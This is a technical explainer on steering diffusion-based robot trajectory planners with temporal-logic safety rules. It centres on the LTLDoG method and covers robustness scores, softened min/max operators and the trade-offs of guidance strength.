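# Constraining diffusion-model robot trajectories with temporal-logic rules at test time

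## Generated robot motion and rules about time

Diffusion planning uses a generative model to produce robot motion. A neural network starts from random numbers and removes noise step by step until they form a trajectory that resembles those in its training data. Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for rules about order and timing, such as "never enter the server room" or "stay out of the kitchen until you are clean". Researchers combine the two to gain control at test time. They steer generation towards trajectories that obey a safety rule stated after training, without changing the network's weights.

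In an early example, *LTLDoG* (Feng, Luan and colleagues, 2024) tested a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot in a lab that mimics a studio apartment, with a kitchen area and a narrow passageway where people sit to one side. The robot enters with a load that it must drop in the kitchen, and it may not use the passageway until it has been to the kitchen. An ordinary diffusion planner does not account for such rules. In real-world trials in the lab, which covered several of them, the planner without guidance brought the robot to its goal every time but never satisfied the rule.

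The failure comes from the training data. Feng and colleagues collected them by having a simulated dog walk to random points on a map of the room, so nothing in the data links the passageway to the kitchen. A model trained to imitate these walks produces a plausible walk to the goal but obeys the rule only by chance. More data of the same kind would not help much, because the rule is given after training and depends on where the dog has already been. A step into the passageway is wrong before the dog visits the kitchen and fine afterward, even if the dog's position and next move are identical.

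### From noise to a trajectory

The planner in those trials was Diffuser, from Janner, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*. A review of 41 papers by Ubukata, Li and Tei (2024), in *Diffusion Model for Planning*, lists it as the first diffusion model for planning. Diffuser treats a plan rather like a picture. A trajectory becomes an array with two rows, one for states and one for actions:

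$$\tau = \begin{bmatrix} s_0 & s_1 & \dots & s_T \\ a_0 & a_1 & \dots & a_T \end{bmatrix}$$

Each column is one time step. The state $s_t$ might hold the robot's position and velocity, and $a_t$ is the action the robot takes in that state. The network generates all the columns together. Many earlier learned planners predicted each state from the previous one, so small errors accumulated. Janner and colleagues also abandoned this approach for a more principled reason: in a plan that must end at a goal, the first action depends on the final state as much as on the current one.

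The subscript $t$ denotes the robot's time step, and the superscript $i$ denotes the denoising step, which runs from $N$ (pure noise) down to 0 (a clean trajectory).

Training starts from a recorded trajectory $\tau^0$ and spoils it. The forward process adds Gaussian noise in $N$ small doses of preset size $\beta_1, \dots, \beta_N$, each between 0 and 1. Write $\alpha_i = 1 - \beta_i$, and let $\bar\alpha_i$ be the product $\alpha_1 \alpha_2 \cdots \alpha_i$. The result after $i$ doses then has a simple form:

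$$\tau^i = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_i}\,\tau^0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_i}\,\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

As $i$ grows, $\bar\alpha_i$ shrinks towards zero and the recorded trajectory fades into noise. The network receives $\tau^i$ and $i$, and learns the score, $\nabla_{\tau^i} \log p_i(\tau^i)$. This gradient of the log-probability of noisy trajectories gives the direction in which a small change to the whole array would make it more like something that came from the data. The training target is the same gradient with the original trajectory held fixed, which equals $-\varepsilon/\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_i}$. Learning the score therefore amounts to predicting the noise, as Diffuser's network does. The network isn't given $\tau^0$, so it minimises its squared-error loss by predicting the average target over every recorded trajectory that could have produced $\tau^i$, and that average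 is the score.

Generation runs the other way. The program draws an array of pure noise, $\tau^N$, and then for each $i$ from $N$ down to 1 it draws

$$\tau^{i-1} \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_i}}\big(\tau^i + (1-\alpha_i)\,s_\theta(\tau^i, i)\big),\; (1-\alpha_i) I\right)$$

where $s_\theta$ is the trained network. Each denoising step pushes the array a little way along the score, rescales it and adds a small amount of fresh noise. Because of the randomness, the same room and the same goal can give a route to the left of a table on one occasion and to the right on the next.

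Diffuser makes the trajectory start at the robot's current state by inpainting, a term from image editing for filling in the missing parts of a picture around the known pixels. After every denoising step, it overwrites $s_0$ with the current state and, if there is a fixed goal, $s_T$ with the goal. The next step adjusts the neighbouring columns to fit, and over many steps the adjustment spreads through the array.

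Inpainting cannot carry the passageway rule. It needs a known value for a known cell, and the rule names no time step for the kitchen visit; one could pin the kitchen to step 40, say, but that would be an arbitrary choice, and it would still not keep the dog out of the passageway during steps 0 to 39. Janner and colleagues do describe a more general device. They multiply the learned distribution by a second function that grades trajectories:

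$$\tilde p(\tau) \propto p_\theta(\tau)\, h(\tau)$$

The first factor is higher for motion that resembles the data, and $h$ encodes what the user wants in this particular case. Inpainting is the extreme case, where $h$ rules out every trajectory that lacks the required values in the required cells. A temporal rule can also serve as $h$ if there is a way to compute a useful number from the rule and a trajectory.

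Diffuser can join pieces of different recordings, which matters for rules that nobody had in mind at training time. Its network uses only nearby time steps in each denoising step, which makes the plan locally consistent, and many denoising steps together make the whole plan coherent. After training only on straight-line trajectories, Diffuser could generate V-shaped ones. The dog's data therefore don't need to include a walk that goes to the kitchen and then down the passageway, as long as they include pieces that connect.

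### Policies that generate only actions

Much of robotics uses a simpler design that generates actions without future states. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) takes the latest few camera observations as input and denoises only a short sequence of future actions, usually called an action chunk. It therefore learns $p(A_t \mid O_t)$, the distribution of actions given observations, whereas Diffuser learns states and actions jointly. The robot executes the first part of the chunk, then the model generates a new one from fresh observations. Skipping the future states saves time. With 100 denoising steps in training but only 10 at test time, each prediction took 0.1 seconds on an Nvidia 3080 graphics card. Across 15 manipulation tasks, the policy beat earlier methods by 46.9% on average. It also omits goal inpainting, which does not fit a prediction window that keeps moving forward.

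Temporal rules are harder to check when the model generates actions without states. "In the kitchen" describes the robot's position, which a list of velocity commands does not contain. In some tasks the actions are themselves target positions, so a program can check them directly against a map. Otherwise the program needs a world model, a learned model that predicts the states that follow from given actions. A chunk of actions may also end long before the robot gets near the kitchen, so the system has to track how much of the rule the robot has already fulfilled from one chunk to the next.

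Newer policies often replace diffusion with flow matching. Lipman, Havasi and colleagues (2024), in *Flow Matching Guide and Code*, describe the simplest version. Take a noise sample $X_0$ and a data sample $X_1$, and draw a straight line between them, $X_t = tX_1 + (1-t)X_0$. A network learns the velocity along the line by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\| u_\theta(X_t, t) - (X_1 - X_0) \big\|^2$$

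To generate something new, the program draws fresh noise at $t = 0$ and follows the learned velocity field to $t = 1$ by solving an ordinary differential equation. (Time here runs from noise to data, the reverse of the diffusion convention.) The starting noise determines the whole path, whereas the diffusion sampler above adds noise throughout sampling. *Generative Predictive Control* (2025) treats flow matching and diffusion as equivalent under some technical conditions. Flow matching matters here because current vision-language-action models, robot policies that turn camera images and a verbal instruction into actions, use it. One of these is π0.5, which *Logic-VLA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adapts to follow temporal-logic requirements.

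### Rules over finite sequences

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, began in computer science as a language for specifying how concurrent programs should behave over an infinite run. A generated trajectory ends, so planners use the finite-trace version, LTLf, which De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, examined in 2013. Its building blocks are atomic propositions, basic statements such as *Kitchen* ("the robot is in the kitchen") that are true or false at each time step. Formulas grow out of these by a short grammar:

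$$\varphi ::= p \mid \neg\varphi \mid \varphi \wedge \psi \mid \bigcirc\varphi \mid \varphi\ \mathsf{U}\ \psi$$

| Formula | Holds at step *t* when |
|---|---|
| *p* | the proposition *p* is true at *t* |
| ¬φ (not) | φ does not hold at *t* |
| φ ∧ ψ (and) | φ and ψ both hold at *t* |
| ○φ (next) | *t* is not the last step, and φ holds at *t* + 1 |
| φ U ψ (until) | ψ holds at some step *t′* from *t* to the last, and φ holds at every step from *t* up to, but not including, *t′* |
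| ◇φ (eventually) | φ holds at some step from *t* to the last |
| □φ (always) | φ holds at every step from *t* to the last |

In the last two rows, "eventually φ" is short for "true until φ", and "always φ" is short for "not eventually not φ". A trajectory satisfies a formula if the formula holds at step 0.

The dog's rule is ¬*Passageway* U *Kitchen*. "Until" requires that the dog visit the kitchen before the trajectory ends, so a dog that enters neither region breaks the rule. A weaker rule, which forbids the passageway before the kitchen but lets the dog skip both, needs an extra clause, which gives (¬*Passageway* U *Kitchen*) ∨ □¬*Passageway*, where ∨ means "or". "Next" is little used in navigation because nobody knows in advance how many time steps lie between two regions, and Feng and colleagues avoided it for that reason.

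The last step of a finite trace has no next step, so ○φ is false there whatever φ is. At that step, "not next φ" is therefore true while "next not φ" is false, as *Finite LTL Synthesis with Environment Assumptions and Quality Measures* (2018) points out. Logicians therefore add a "weak next", which *Time to Reason* (2026) defines as requiring φ at the next instant only if there is one. Over an infinite run, "always eventually *Charger*" requires a robot to return to its charger again and again. De Giacomo and Vardi show that over a finite trace, both this formula and "eventually always *Charger*" mean only that the robot is at the charger at the last step.

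An advantage of finite traces is that every formula has a definite verdict at the last step. An observer who has seen only part of an infinite run can be sure of only some verdicts. For example, one entry into a forbidden room shows that the robot has violated "never enter", but no amount of staying out shows that it has satisfied the rule. The limitation of finite traces is that "never" applies only until the plan ends, so a robot that enters the room one step later has not violated the rule.

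A rule may also be impossible to satisfy, which is hard to check in general. Deciding whether any finite trace satisfies a given LTLf formula is PSPACE-complete, or NP-complete for traces of bounded length, according to *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026). Even if a formula is satisfiable, the walls of the room may block every path that would satisfy it.

LTLf can express the order of events, but not times in seconds or distances in centimetres. Signal temporal logic (STL) can express both. Maler and Ničković (2004) introduced it in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* for checking continuous signals. STL replaces bare propositions with numerical predicates of the form $\mu(s_t) \ge 0$. Wang and colleagues give the example $\mu(s_t) = \|s_t - O\| - d_{\min}$, which is non-negative when the robot keeps at least the distance $d_{\min}$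 from an obstacle at $O$. The temporal operators $\Diamond_{[a,b]}$, $\Box_{[a,b]}$ and $\mathsf{U}_{[a,b]}$ apply only to the interval from $a$ to $b$ time units ahead. A single formula from Maler and Ničković requires a signal to always stay below 6 in absolute value and, whenever a trigger rises, to drop below 1 within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300.

Definitions of the bounded "until" differ slightly, and the difference can matter for a safety norm. The robustness rule in *Logic-based Resilience Computation of Power Systems Against Frequency Requirements* (2025) requires the left-hand condition to hold from the present moment, while the definition in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) requires it only from the start of the time window. Suppose the dog must stay out of the passageway until it reaches the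 kitchen, which it must do between 10 and 60 seconds from now. The second definition allows it to enter the passageway during the first ten seconds. Both definitions give the same verdict when the window starts at zero and the two regions do not overlap.

### Reading a trajectory against a rule

The labelling function connects a trajectory, which is an array of numbers, to a formula that refers to places such as a kitchen. Given a state and action, it returns the set of atomic propositions that hold there. For a mobile robot with a map, it can simply test whether the position lies inside a region. Every later step depends on these labels, so if someone has drawn the kitchen a metre too far to the left, the rule will be enforced in the wrong place.

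Once the trajectory has labels, a program can track the rule with an automaton, a finite machine that reads one set of labels at a time. The dog's rule needs three states. The machine starts in *waiting*. If the labels include *Kitchen*, it moves to *fulfilled* and stays there. If they include *Passageway* but not *Kitchen*, it moves to *violated* and stays there. Otherwise, it remains in *waiting*. The trajectory satisfies the formula if the machine ends in *fulfilled*. Ending in *waiting* counts as failure because the dog never visited the kitchen. Every LTLf formula has an equivalent automaton, though it can be much larger than this one. Some automata, however, have no equivalent LTLf formula. De Giacomo and Vardi give a simple example, an automaton that accepts only traces with an even number of steps.

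Another way to do the same bookkeeping is to rewrite the formula as time passes. Feng, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Meets Options*, use this technique, called progression, in a later planner. Its rule for "until" is

$$\mathrm{prog}(\sigma, \varphi\ \mathsf{U}\ \psi) = \mathrm{prog}(\sigma, \psi) \vee \big(\mathrm{prog}(\sigma, \varphi) \wedge (\varphi\ \mathsf{U}\ \psi)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ stands for the current labels. Put the dog in the kitchen and the right-hand side becomes *true*. In the passageway, with no kitchen visit yet, it becomes *false*. Anywhere else it gives back the original formula, which is what remains to be done.

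Automata and progression only determine whether a trajectory satisfies the formula, which is not enough information to steer a diffusion model. A trajectory that clips the edge of the passageway by a centimetre violates the formula just as one that runs down the middle does, and slightly improving either one doesn't change the result. Robustness is instead a number that is positive when the trajectory satisfies the formula and negative when it violates it, and its size is the margin.

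The construction starts from a labelling function that returns numbers. For a circular region with centre $c$ and radius $r$, Feng and colleagues use $r - \|s_t - c\|$. This is a signed distance: positive inside the region, negative outside, and equal in size to the distance from the boundary. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, built their theory on such distances. The value $\rho$ of a larger formula then follows from its parts:

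- "Not" flips the sign: $\rho(\neg\varphi, t) = -\rho(\varphi, t)$.
- "And" takes the minimum of the two values, and "or" the maximum.
- "Always" takes the minimum over the time steps in question, and "eventually" the maximum.
- "Until" combines them:

$$\rho(\varphi\ \mathsf{U}\ \psi, t) = \max_{t' \ge t}\ \min\Big(\rho(\psi, t'),\ \min_{t \le t'' < t'} \rho(\varphi, t'')\Big)$$

Every step $t'$ is a candidate for when "φ until ψ" is fulfilled. Its score is how well ψ holds at $t'$ or how well φ held at its weakest point before $t'$, whichever is lower. The rule's overall score is the highest of these.

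In an example trajectory of five steps, numbered from 0, the passageway margins are −1.2, −0.6, −0.3, −0.9 and −1.5 metres, so the dog stays outside the passageway and comes no closer than 0.3 metres. The kitchen margins are −2.0, −1.4, −0.7, 0.2 and 0.4 metres, so it enters the kitchen at step 3.

| Step | "Not Passageway" | Kitchen | Smallest "not Passageway" value so far (earlier steps only) | Smaller of the two preceding columns |
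|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | −2.0 | none (+∞) | −2.0 |
| 1 | 0.6 | −1.4 | 1.2 | −1.4 |
| 2 | 0.3 | −0.7 | 0.6 | −0.7 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The trajectory's robustness is 0.3, the largest entry in the final column. The dog already satisfies the rule at step 3, but it is only 20 centimetres inside the kitchen. Step 4 gives a higher value, which is limited by how close the dog came to the passageway at step 2.

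If the passageway margin at step 2 is +0.3 instead of −0.3, the dog stands 30 centimetres inside the passageway, and "not Passageway" has the value −0.3. Every later candidate includes this violation, so none can score above −0.3, and steps 3 and 4 both score exactly that. Steps 0 to 2 still score −2.0, −1.4 and −0.7. The maximum is therefore −0.3, however far the dog later moves into the kitchen.

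*Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) states as a theorem that a positive value guarantees that the trajectory satisfies the formula and a negative value guarantees that it does not. A value of exactly zero does not determine whether the formula is satisfied. The example also shows a weakness. In the original trajectory, small changes to any of the other nine margins do not change the value of 0.3, so a gradient acts on only one time step. In LTLDoG, Feng and colleagues use softened versions of the minimum and maximum to keep the evaluation differentiable.

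Fainekos and Pappas proved that if a signal satisfies a formula with robustness ε, any signal that stays within ε of it also satisfies the formula. For the dog, a walk that stays less than 30 centimetres from the planned position at every step still obeys the rule. The guarantee holds only if the margins are true distances, and it covers only the sampled steps. The dog might still cut a corner of the passageway between steps 2 and 3, and ruling that out requires a separate bound on how far it can move between samples.

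A robot's actual motion can differ from the generated trajectory. Planning satisfaction is the share of generated trajectories that satisfy the formula. Execution satisfaction, which papers often call rollout satisfaction, is the share of runs in which the robot's actual motion satisfies it. A plan that passes through a wall on its way to the kitchen can satisfy the formula, but a robot that tries to follow it will end up somewhere else. Even when the plan is sound, the low-level controller, the program that drives the robot from one planned position to the next, can cause the robot to break the rule. In a maze where an agent had to avoid certain blocks, 99.0% of the plans from one version of LTLDoG satisfied the rule, but with a controller that headed greedily for the next position, only 73.0% of runs did. Feng and colleagues then tried a more conservative controller, which checked that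 the agent had reached each planned position before moving on, and 90.6% of runs satisfied the rule.

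## How LTLDoG turns a formula into guidance

LTLDoG keeps Diffuser's trained network and changes only the denoising loop. After each ordinary denoising step, it moves the trajectory slightly in a direction that should raise the robustness of the formula. Feng and colleagues derive this direction from Bayes' rule, then approximate it to make it computable. Because of the approximations, a guided plan can still violate the formula, or satisfy it by passing through a wall.

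### Splitting the score

Let $y = 1$ mean that the finished trajectory satisfies the formula φ. The planner should draw from $p(\tau^0 \mid y = 1)$, the distribution of trajectories that resemble the data and also satisfy φ. (Inpainting still fixes the start and the goal.) To reach this distribution by denoising, the program needs its score at every noise level, and Bayes' rule gives

$$\nabla_{\tau^i} \log p_i(\tau^i \mid y=1) = \nabla_{\tau^i} \log p_i(\tau^i) + \nabla_{\tau^i} \log p_i(y=1 \mid \tau^i)$$

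Bayes' rule also contains the overall probability of satisfying φ, but this does not depend on $\tau^i$, so its gradient is zero.

The first term on the right is the score that Diffuser's network has already learned. Only the second term involves the rule. It is the direction in which a small change to the noisy array makes denoising more likely to end in a trajectory that satisfies the rule. Because the two terms are added, a user can supply the rule after training without changing the network.

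The satisfaction term is hard to compute exactly. Many clean trajectories could lie behind one noisy array, and the probability is an average over all of them:

$$p_i(y=1 \mid \tau^i) = \int p(y=1 \mid \tau^0)\, p(\tau^0 \mid \tau^i)\, d\tau^0$$

Estimating this integral directly would require finishing the denoising many times from every intermediate array. LTLDoG instead evaluates the rule on a single trajectory, the average of the possible clean ones. This shortcut comes from work on inverse problems, such as recovering a sharp image from a blurred one.

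Tweedie's formula gives this average at almost no cost. Rearranging the forward process gives $\tau^0 = (\tau^i - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_i}\,\varepsilon)/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_i}$. The noise $\varepsilon$ is unknown, but the score equals the average of $-\varepsilon/\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_i}$ over every recorded trajectory that could have produced $\tau^i$. Taking the average of both sides and substituting the score gives

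$$\hat\tau^0 = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_i}}\Big(\tau^i + (1-\bar\alpha_i)\, s_\theta(\tau^i, i)\Big)$$

The network output used for denoising therefore also gives an estimate of the finished plan, and the program can check that estimate against the rule.

Late in the process, little noise remains and the estimate is close to the final plan. Early on, the estimate averages very different routes, and the average can have properties that none of them has. For example, if half of the possible routes pass a table on the left and half on the right, each with half a metre to spare, their average runs straight through the table. The estimate then violates a rule against touching the table, although every route the model might produce would satisfy it. An estimate can also appear safe when every route breaks the rule. If half of the routes crossed a forbidden strip on one side of a clear gap and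 half crossed a strip on the other side, their average could run down the gap.

### Replacing the verdict with a number

The derivation still needs $p(y \mid \tau)$, the probability of each verdict for a clean trajectory. Feng and colleagues begin with

$$p(y \mid \tau) = Z\, e^{\mathbb{1}[\,y\, =\, \mathbb{1}[\tau \models \varphi]\,]}$$

where $\tau \models \varphi$ means that τ satisfies φ and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The exponent is 1 if $y$ matches the true verdict and 0 if it doesn't. The constant $Z$ makes the two probabilities sum to one, so it equals $1/(1+e)$. A satisfying trajectory thus has a probability of about 0.73 of $y = 1$, and a violating one has about 0.27.

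Like the bare verdict of an automaton, this likelihood has no useful gradient. Feng and colleagues therefore replace the verdict with a softened robustness value $f(\varphi, L(\tau))$, where the labelling function $L$ returns signed distances:

$$p(y \mid \tau) = Z\, e^{(2y-1)\, f(\varphi,\, L(\tau))}$$

For $y = 1$ the exponent is simply $f$. The logarithm cancels the exponential, and the satisfaction term becomes

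$$\nabla_{\tau^i} \log p_i(y=1 \mid \tau^i) \approx \nabla_{\tau^i} f\big(\varphi, L(\hat\tau^0)\big)$$

The last step treats $Z$ as a constant, but with the softened value it varies between trajectories, because the two probabilities sum to one only if $Z = 1/(e^f + e^{-f})$. Accounting for this variation would multiply the gradient by $2/(1+e^{2f})$, which shrinks towards zero as the margin grows. LTLDoG omits this factor, so the guidance stays at full strength even after the estimate satisfies the rule. In terms of the product $p_\theta(\tau)\,h(\tau)$ from Janner and colleagues, LTLDoG uses $h(\tau) = e^{f(\tau)}$, so a larger margin always gives a plan more weight.

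The strength of this preference depends on the unit of distance. If one walk clears the passageway by 0.3 metres and another goes 0.3 metres into it, measuring $f$ in metres makes $h$ larger for the safe walk by a factor of $e^{0.6}$, or about 1.8. Measuring $f$ in centimetres makes the factor $e^{60}$, or about $10^{26}$. Neither unit is more correct, so whoever sets up the planner has to adjust the strength by other means.

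### The price of a smooth minimum

For the softened operators, LTLDoG relies on an evaluator called Differentiable Temporal Logic. Xu, Rawat and colleagues (2022), in *Don’t Pour Cereal into Coffee*, built it to train networks that label the actions in cooking videos, where a person cannot pour water before taking a cup. They replace the minimum of $n$ numbers with a log-sum-exp:

$$\min{}^{\gamma}(x_1, \dots, x_n) = -\frac{1}{\gamma} \ln \sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{-\gamma x_j}, \qquad \max{}^{\gamma}(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \frac{1}{\gamma} \ln \sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\gamma x_j}$$

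The parameter γ sets the sharpness of the soft operators, which approach the exact ones as γ grows. Its inverse, $1/\gamma$, is often called the temperature. Xu and colleagues used γ = 1 in their video experiments. The LTLDoG paper uses the same symbols, $\min^\gamma$ and $\max^\gamma$, but doesn't give a formula for them or a value of γ. According to its appendix, an adapted version of Xu and colleagues' software calculated the training values for one of the two variants.

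Softening spreads the gradient over several time steps. Take the walk from the earlier example, whose distances from the passageway were 1.2, 0.6, 0.3, 0.9 and 1.5 metres, and evaluate "always not *Passageway*". Each step's share of the gradient is proportional to $e^{-\gamma x_j}$:

| Minimum | Value | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.300 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
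| Soft, γ = 10 | 0.295 | <0.1% | 4.7% | 95.0% | 0.2% | <0.1% |
| Soft, γ = 1 | −0.798 | 14% | 25% | 33% | 18% | 10% |

At γ = 1, the gradient moves the whole walk away from the passageway, but the value is badly wrong. The evaluator returns −0.8 even though the dog never comes closer than 30 centimetres. At γ = 10, the value is nearly exact, but almost all of the gradient again acts on one step.

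The error has a definite direction. A soft minimum is never above the true minimum, and it can be as much as $(\ln n)/\gamma$ below it. A soft maximum is never below the true maximum and can exceed it by the same amount. With a temperature of 0.1, two margins of 0.05 have a soft minimum of

$$0.05 - 0.1 \ln 2 \approx -0.019$$

so two satisfied conditions joined by "and" appear violated. Two margins of −0.05 have a soft maximum of about +0.019, so two violated conditions joined by "or" appear satisfied.

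For a safety norm, the soft maximum is more dangerous than the soft minimum. "Never enter the passageway" needs only a minimum over time, so softening makes the planner overcautious. "Eventually visit the kitchen" needs a maximum over time, and its possible error grows with the length of the plan. LTLDoG's plans in its smallest maze cover 256 time steps, so at a temperature of γ = 0.1 the error can reach 0.55. A robot dog that stayed half a metre outside the kitchen for the whole plan would receive a value of about +0.05 for "eventually *Kitchen*", which counts as satisfied. At γ = 1, it could stay five metres away and still receive a positive value.

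Xu and colleagues prove that a positive value implies satisfaction, but only in the limit as γ goes to infinity. Another approach is to redesign the operator. *TLINet* (2024), a neural network that learns STL formulas from data, uses approximations of the maximum that are meant to preserve the correct verdict. A planner can also keep the soft operators for guidance and test the finished plan with exact ones. This adds almost no computation and catches false positives, although the planner has to generate another plan each time it catches one.

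### LTLDoG's version of "until"

"Until" requires more than softening. Instead of scoring every step as a possible moment of fulfilment, as exact robustness does, Feng and colleagues use a shorter rule:

$$f_t(\varphi\ \mathsf{U}\ \psi) = \min{}^{\gamma}\big\{ f_{t:k}(\varphi),\ f_t(\Diamond\psi) \big\}$$

where $k$ is the first step from $t$ onward at which ψ has a positive value. They adapted it from the "weak until" of Xu and colleagues, which is also satisfied if φ always holds and ψ never does. The added term, "eventually ψ", makes the value negative if the dog never reaches the kitchen, as the dog's rule requires.

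With exact minima and maxima, the shorter rule gives the correct verdict in the dog's case, where the kitchen and the passageway do not overlap. Its size can be far off, however, because "eventually ψ" takes the best value of ψ at any time, even long after the first visit. Suppose the dog barely enters the kitchen, uses the passageway as it is then allowed to, and later returns to the kitchen:

| Step | "Not *Passageway*" | *Kitchen* |
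|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | −2.0 |
| 1 | 0.6 | −1.4 |
| 2 | 0.3 | −0.7 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.02 |
| 4 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

The exact robustness is 0.02, because the dog is only two centimetres inside the kitchen at step 3, and if it misses the kitchen then, walking down the passageway at step 4 breaks the rule. LTLDoG's formula combines the smallest clearance up to step 3, which is 0.3, with the deepest kitchen position at any step, which is 0.4. The result is 0.3, fifteen times the true margin. Fainekos and Pappas's guarantee that any walk within the margin of the planned one also satisfies the rule does not hold for a margin of 0.3.

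If we move the dog back by four centimetres at step 3, its kitchen margin there becomes −0.02. The exact robustness falls only from 0.02 to −0.02, and its gradient moves step 3 towards the kitchen. In LTLDoG's formula, $k$ jumps from 3 to 5, so the passageway at step 4 now falls within the checked period and the value drops from 0.3 to −0.5. Its gradient pushes step 4 half a metre out of the passageway, although moving step 3 by two centimetres would have been enough. Softening the minimum does not remove this jump, because $k$ is a whole number and has no gradient.

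### LTLDoG-S: differentiating the checker

Feng and colleagues call their main variant LTLDoG-S. It works with any LTLf formula, provided that the labelling function is differentiable, as signed distances to regions on a map are. The program starts from pure noise and repeats five operations for each denoising step:

1. The diffusion network computes the score of the current noisy trajectory $\tau^i$.
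2. Tweedie's formula converts the score into the clean estimate $\hat\tau^0$.
3. The program mixes $\tau^i$ with $\hat\tau^0$ and adds fresh noise $\varepsilon$, which gives a less noisy trajectory:

$$\tau^{i-1} = \frac{\sqrt{\alpha_i}\,(1-\bar\alpha_{i-1})}{1-\bar\alpha_i}\,\tau^i + \frac{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{i-1}}\,(1-\alpha_i)}{1-\bar\alpha_i}\,\hat\tau^0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_i}\,\varepsilon$$

4. The labelling function measures $\hat\tau^0$ against each region, the evaluator combines the margins into $f$, and automatic differentiation finds how $f$ changes with $\tau^i$.
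5. The program adds the gradient, multiplied by a step size $\zeta_i$:

$$\tau^{i-1} \leftarrow \tau^{i-1} + \zeta_i \nabla_{\tau^i} f\big(\varphi, L(\hat\tau^0)\big)$$

The third operation is Diffuser's ordinary denoising step, written in terms of $\hat\tau^0$. Replacing $\hat\tau^0$ with Tweedie's formula turns the first two terms into $\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_i}}\big(\tau^i + (1-\alpha_i)\,s_\theta(\tau^i, i)\big)$. LTLDoG-S is therefore the same as the unguided planner when every step size is zero.

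The gradient in the fourth operation is with respect to the noisy trajectory, although the evaluator sees only the clean estimate. The program has to differentiate through Tweedie's formula, and so through the diffusion network itself. By the chain rule, it multiplies the gradient at the clean estimate by the matrix $\partial\hat\tau^0/\partial\tau^i$. If the score is exact, this matrix equals

$$\frac{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_i}}{1-\bar\alpha_i}\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\tau^0 \mid \tau^i\big)$$

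The covariance measures how the parts of the possible clean trajectories vary together. In smooth walks, a dog that is further left at step 40 is usually further left at steps 39 and 41 too. So if only step 40 lies in the passageway, the guidance also moves the neighbouring steps, and the plan can bend around the region instead of having a single point displaced.

### LTLDoG-R: learning the value from noisy trajectories

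LTLDoG-S cannot be used if the labelling function has no known, differentiable form. Feng and colleagues give the example of a proposition whose truth is uncertain because the physical dynamics are unknown. Their other variant, LTLDoG-R, trains a second network to predict robustness.

For each recorded trajectory and formula, the program calculates the softened robustness once and stores it. It then adds noise to the trajectory and trains the second network to predict the stored value from the noisy version, the noise level and the formula. The labelling function only has to return numbers for recorded motion, so it doesn't have to be differentiable. At test time, the planner takes an ordinary denoising step and adds $\zeta_i$ times the second network's guidance direction, which replaces the gradient of the satisfaction term. This step needs neither Tweedie's formula nor a derivative of the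 diffusion network.

LTLDoG-R also avoids evaluating an average of different routes, as LTLDoG-S does. A network trained to minimise squared error predicts the average of its targets, so LTLDoG-R learns the average robustness of the clean trajectories behind a noisy one. In the example with the table, both routes have a robustness of 0.5, so LTLDoG-R would ideally predict 0.5. LTLDoG-S would average the routes into a path through the table and calculate a negative robustness.

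Averaging robustness isn't exact either, because under the likelihood $e^f$ the correct quantity is the logarithm of the average of $e^f$. If half of the possible trajectories have a robustness of 3 and half have −3, the average robustness is zero, but the correct quantity is about 2.3 because the likelihood gives the satisfying trajectories far more weight.

The second network receives the formula as a graph whose nodes are operators and propositions and whose edges show how they combine. A relational graph convolutional network, which passes information along several types of edge, turns this graph into a list of numbers. One formula from the maze experiments is $\neg p_3\ \mathsf{U}\ (p_5 \wedge (\neg p_2\ \mathsf{U}\ p_0))$, which means the agent must avoid region 3 until it reaches region 5, and then avoid region 2 until it reaches region 0. After training on many formulas of this kind,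 the network can handle new ones that have the same structure but different regions.

Feng and colleagues claim this ability to generalise only for new formulas with the same structure as those in training. Someone who adds a rule of a different form, such as "return to the charger whenever the battery is low", has no reason to trust the network's prediction and may have to retrain it. The weights of the motion model stay fixed in both variants, but only LTLDoG-S accepts an arbitrary new formula without further training.

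### A preference for obeying the rule

Neither variant forbids trajectories that violate the formula, because that would require $h$ to be zero for all of them. Before softening, Feng and colleagues' likelihood gives satisfying trajectories a weight of $e$, or about 2.72, and violating ones a weight of 1.

A short calculation shows how weak that is. Let $q$ be the share of unguided plans that satisfy the rule, and let $w$ be the weight of a satisfying plan relative to a violating one. Exact sampling from the reweighted distribution produces satisfying plans at the rate

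$$\frac{wq}{wq + (1-q)}$$

In the maze where the agent had to avoid certain blocks, 9.5% of the unguided plans satisfied the rule. With $w = e$, the share rises to only 22%. Reaching 99% requires

$$w = \frac{0.99}{0.01} \times \frac{0.905}{0.095} \approx 943$$

which corresponds to an exponent of about 6.85 instead of 1. LTLDoG-S did reach that rate in this maze, so in practice its guidance must be much stronger than the original likelihood implies.

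The required weight also depends on how often the unguided model obeys the rule. If one plan in 10,000 does, the weight must be about 990,000 to raise that share to 99%. If the model never generates a plan that satisfies the rule, no weight is sufficient, because reweighting cannot make a plan with zero probability possible. A fixed setting can therefore work well for a rule that the data often satisfy and fail for one they rarely satisfy, and the user may not know in advance which case applies.

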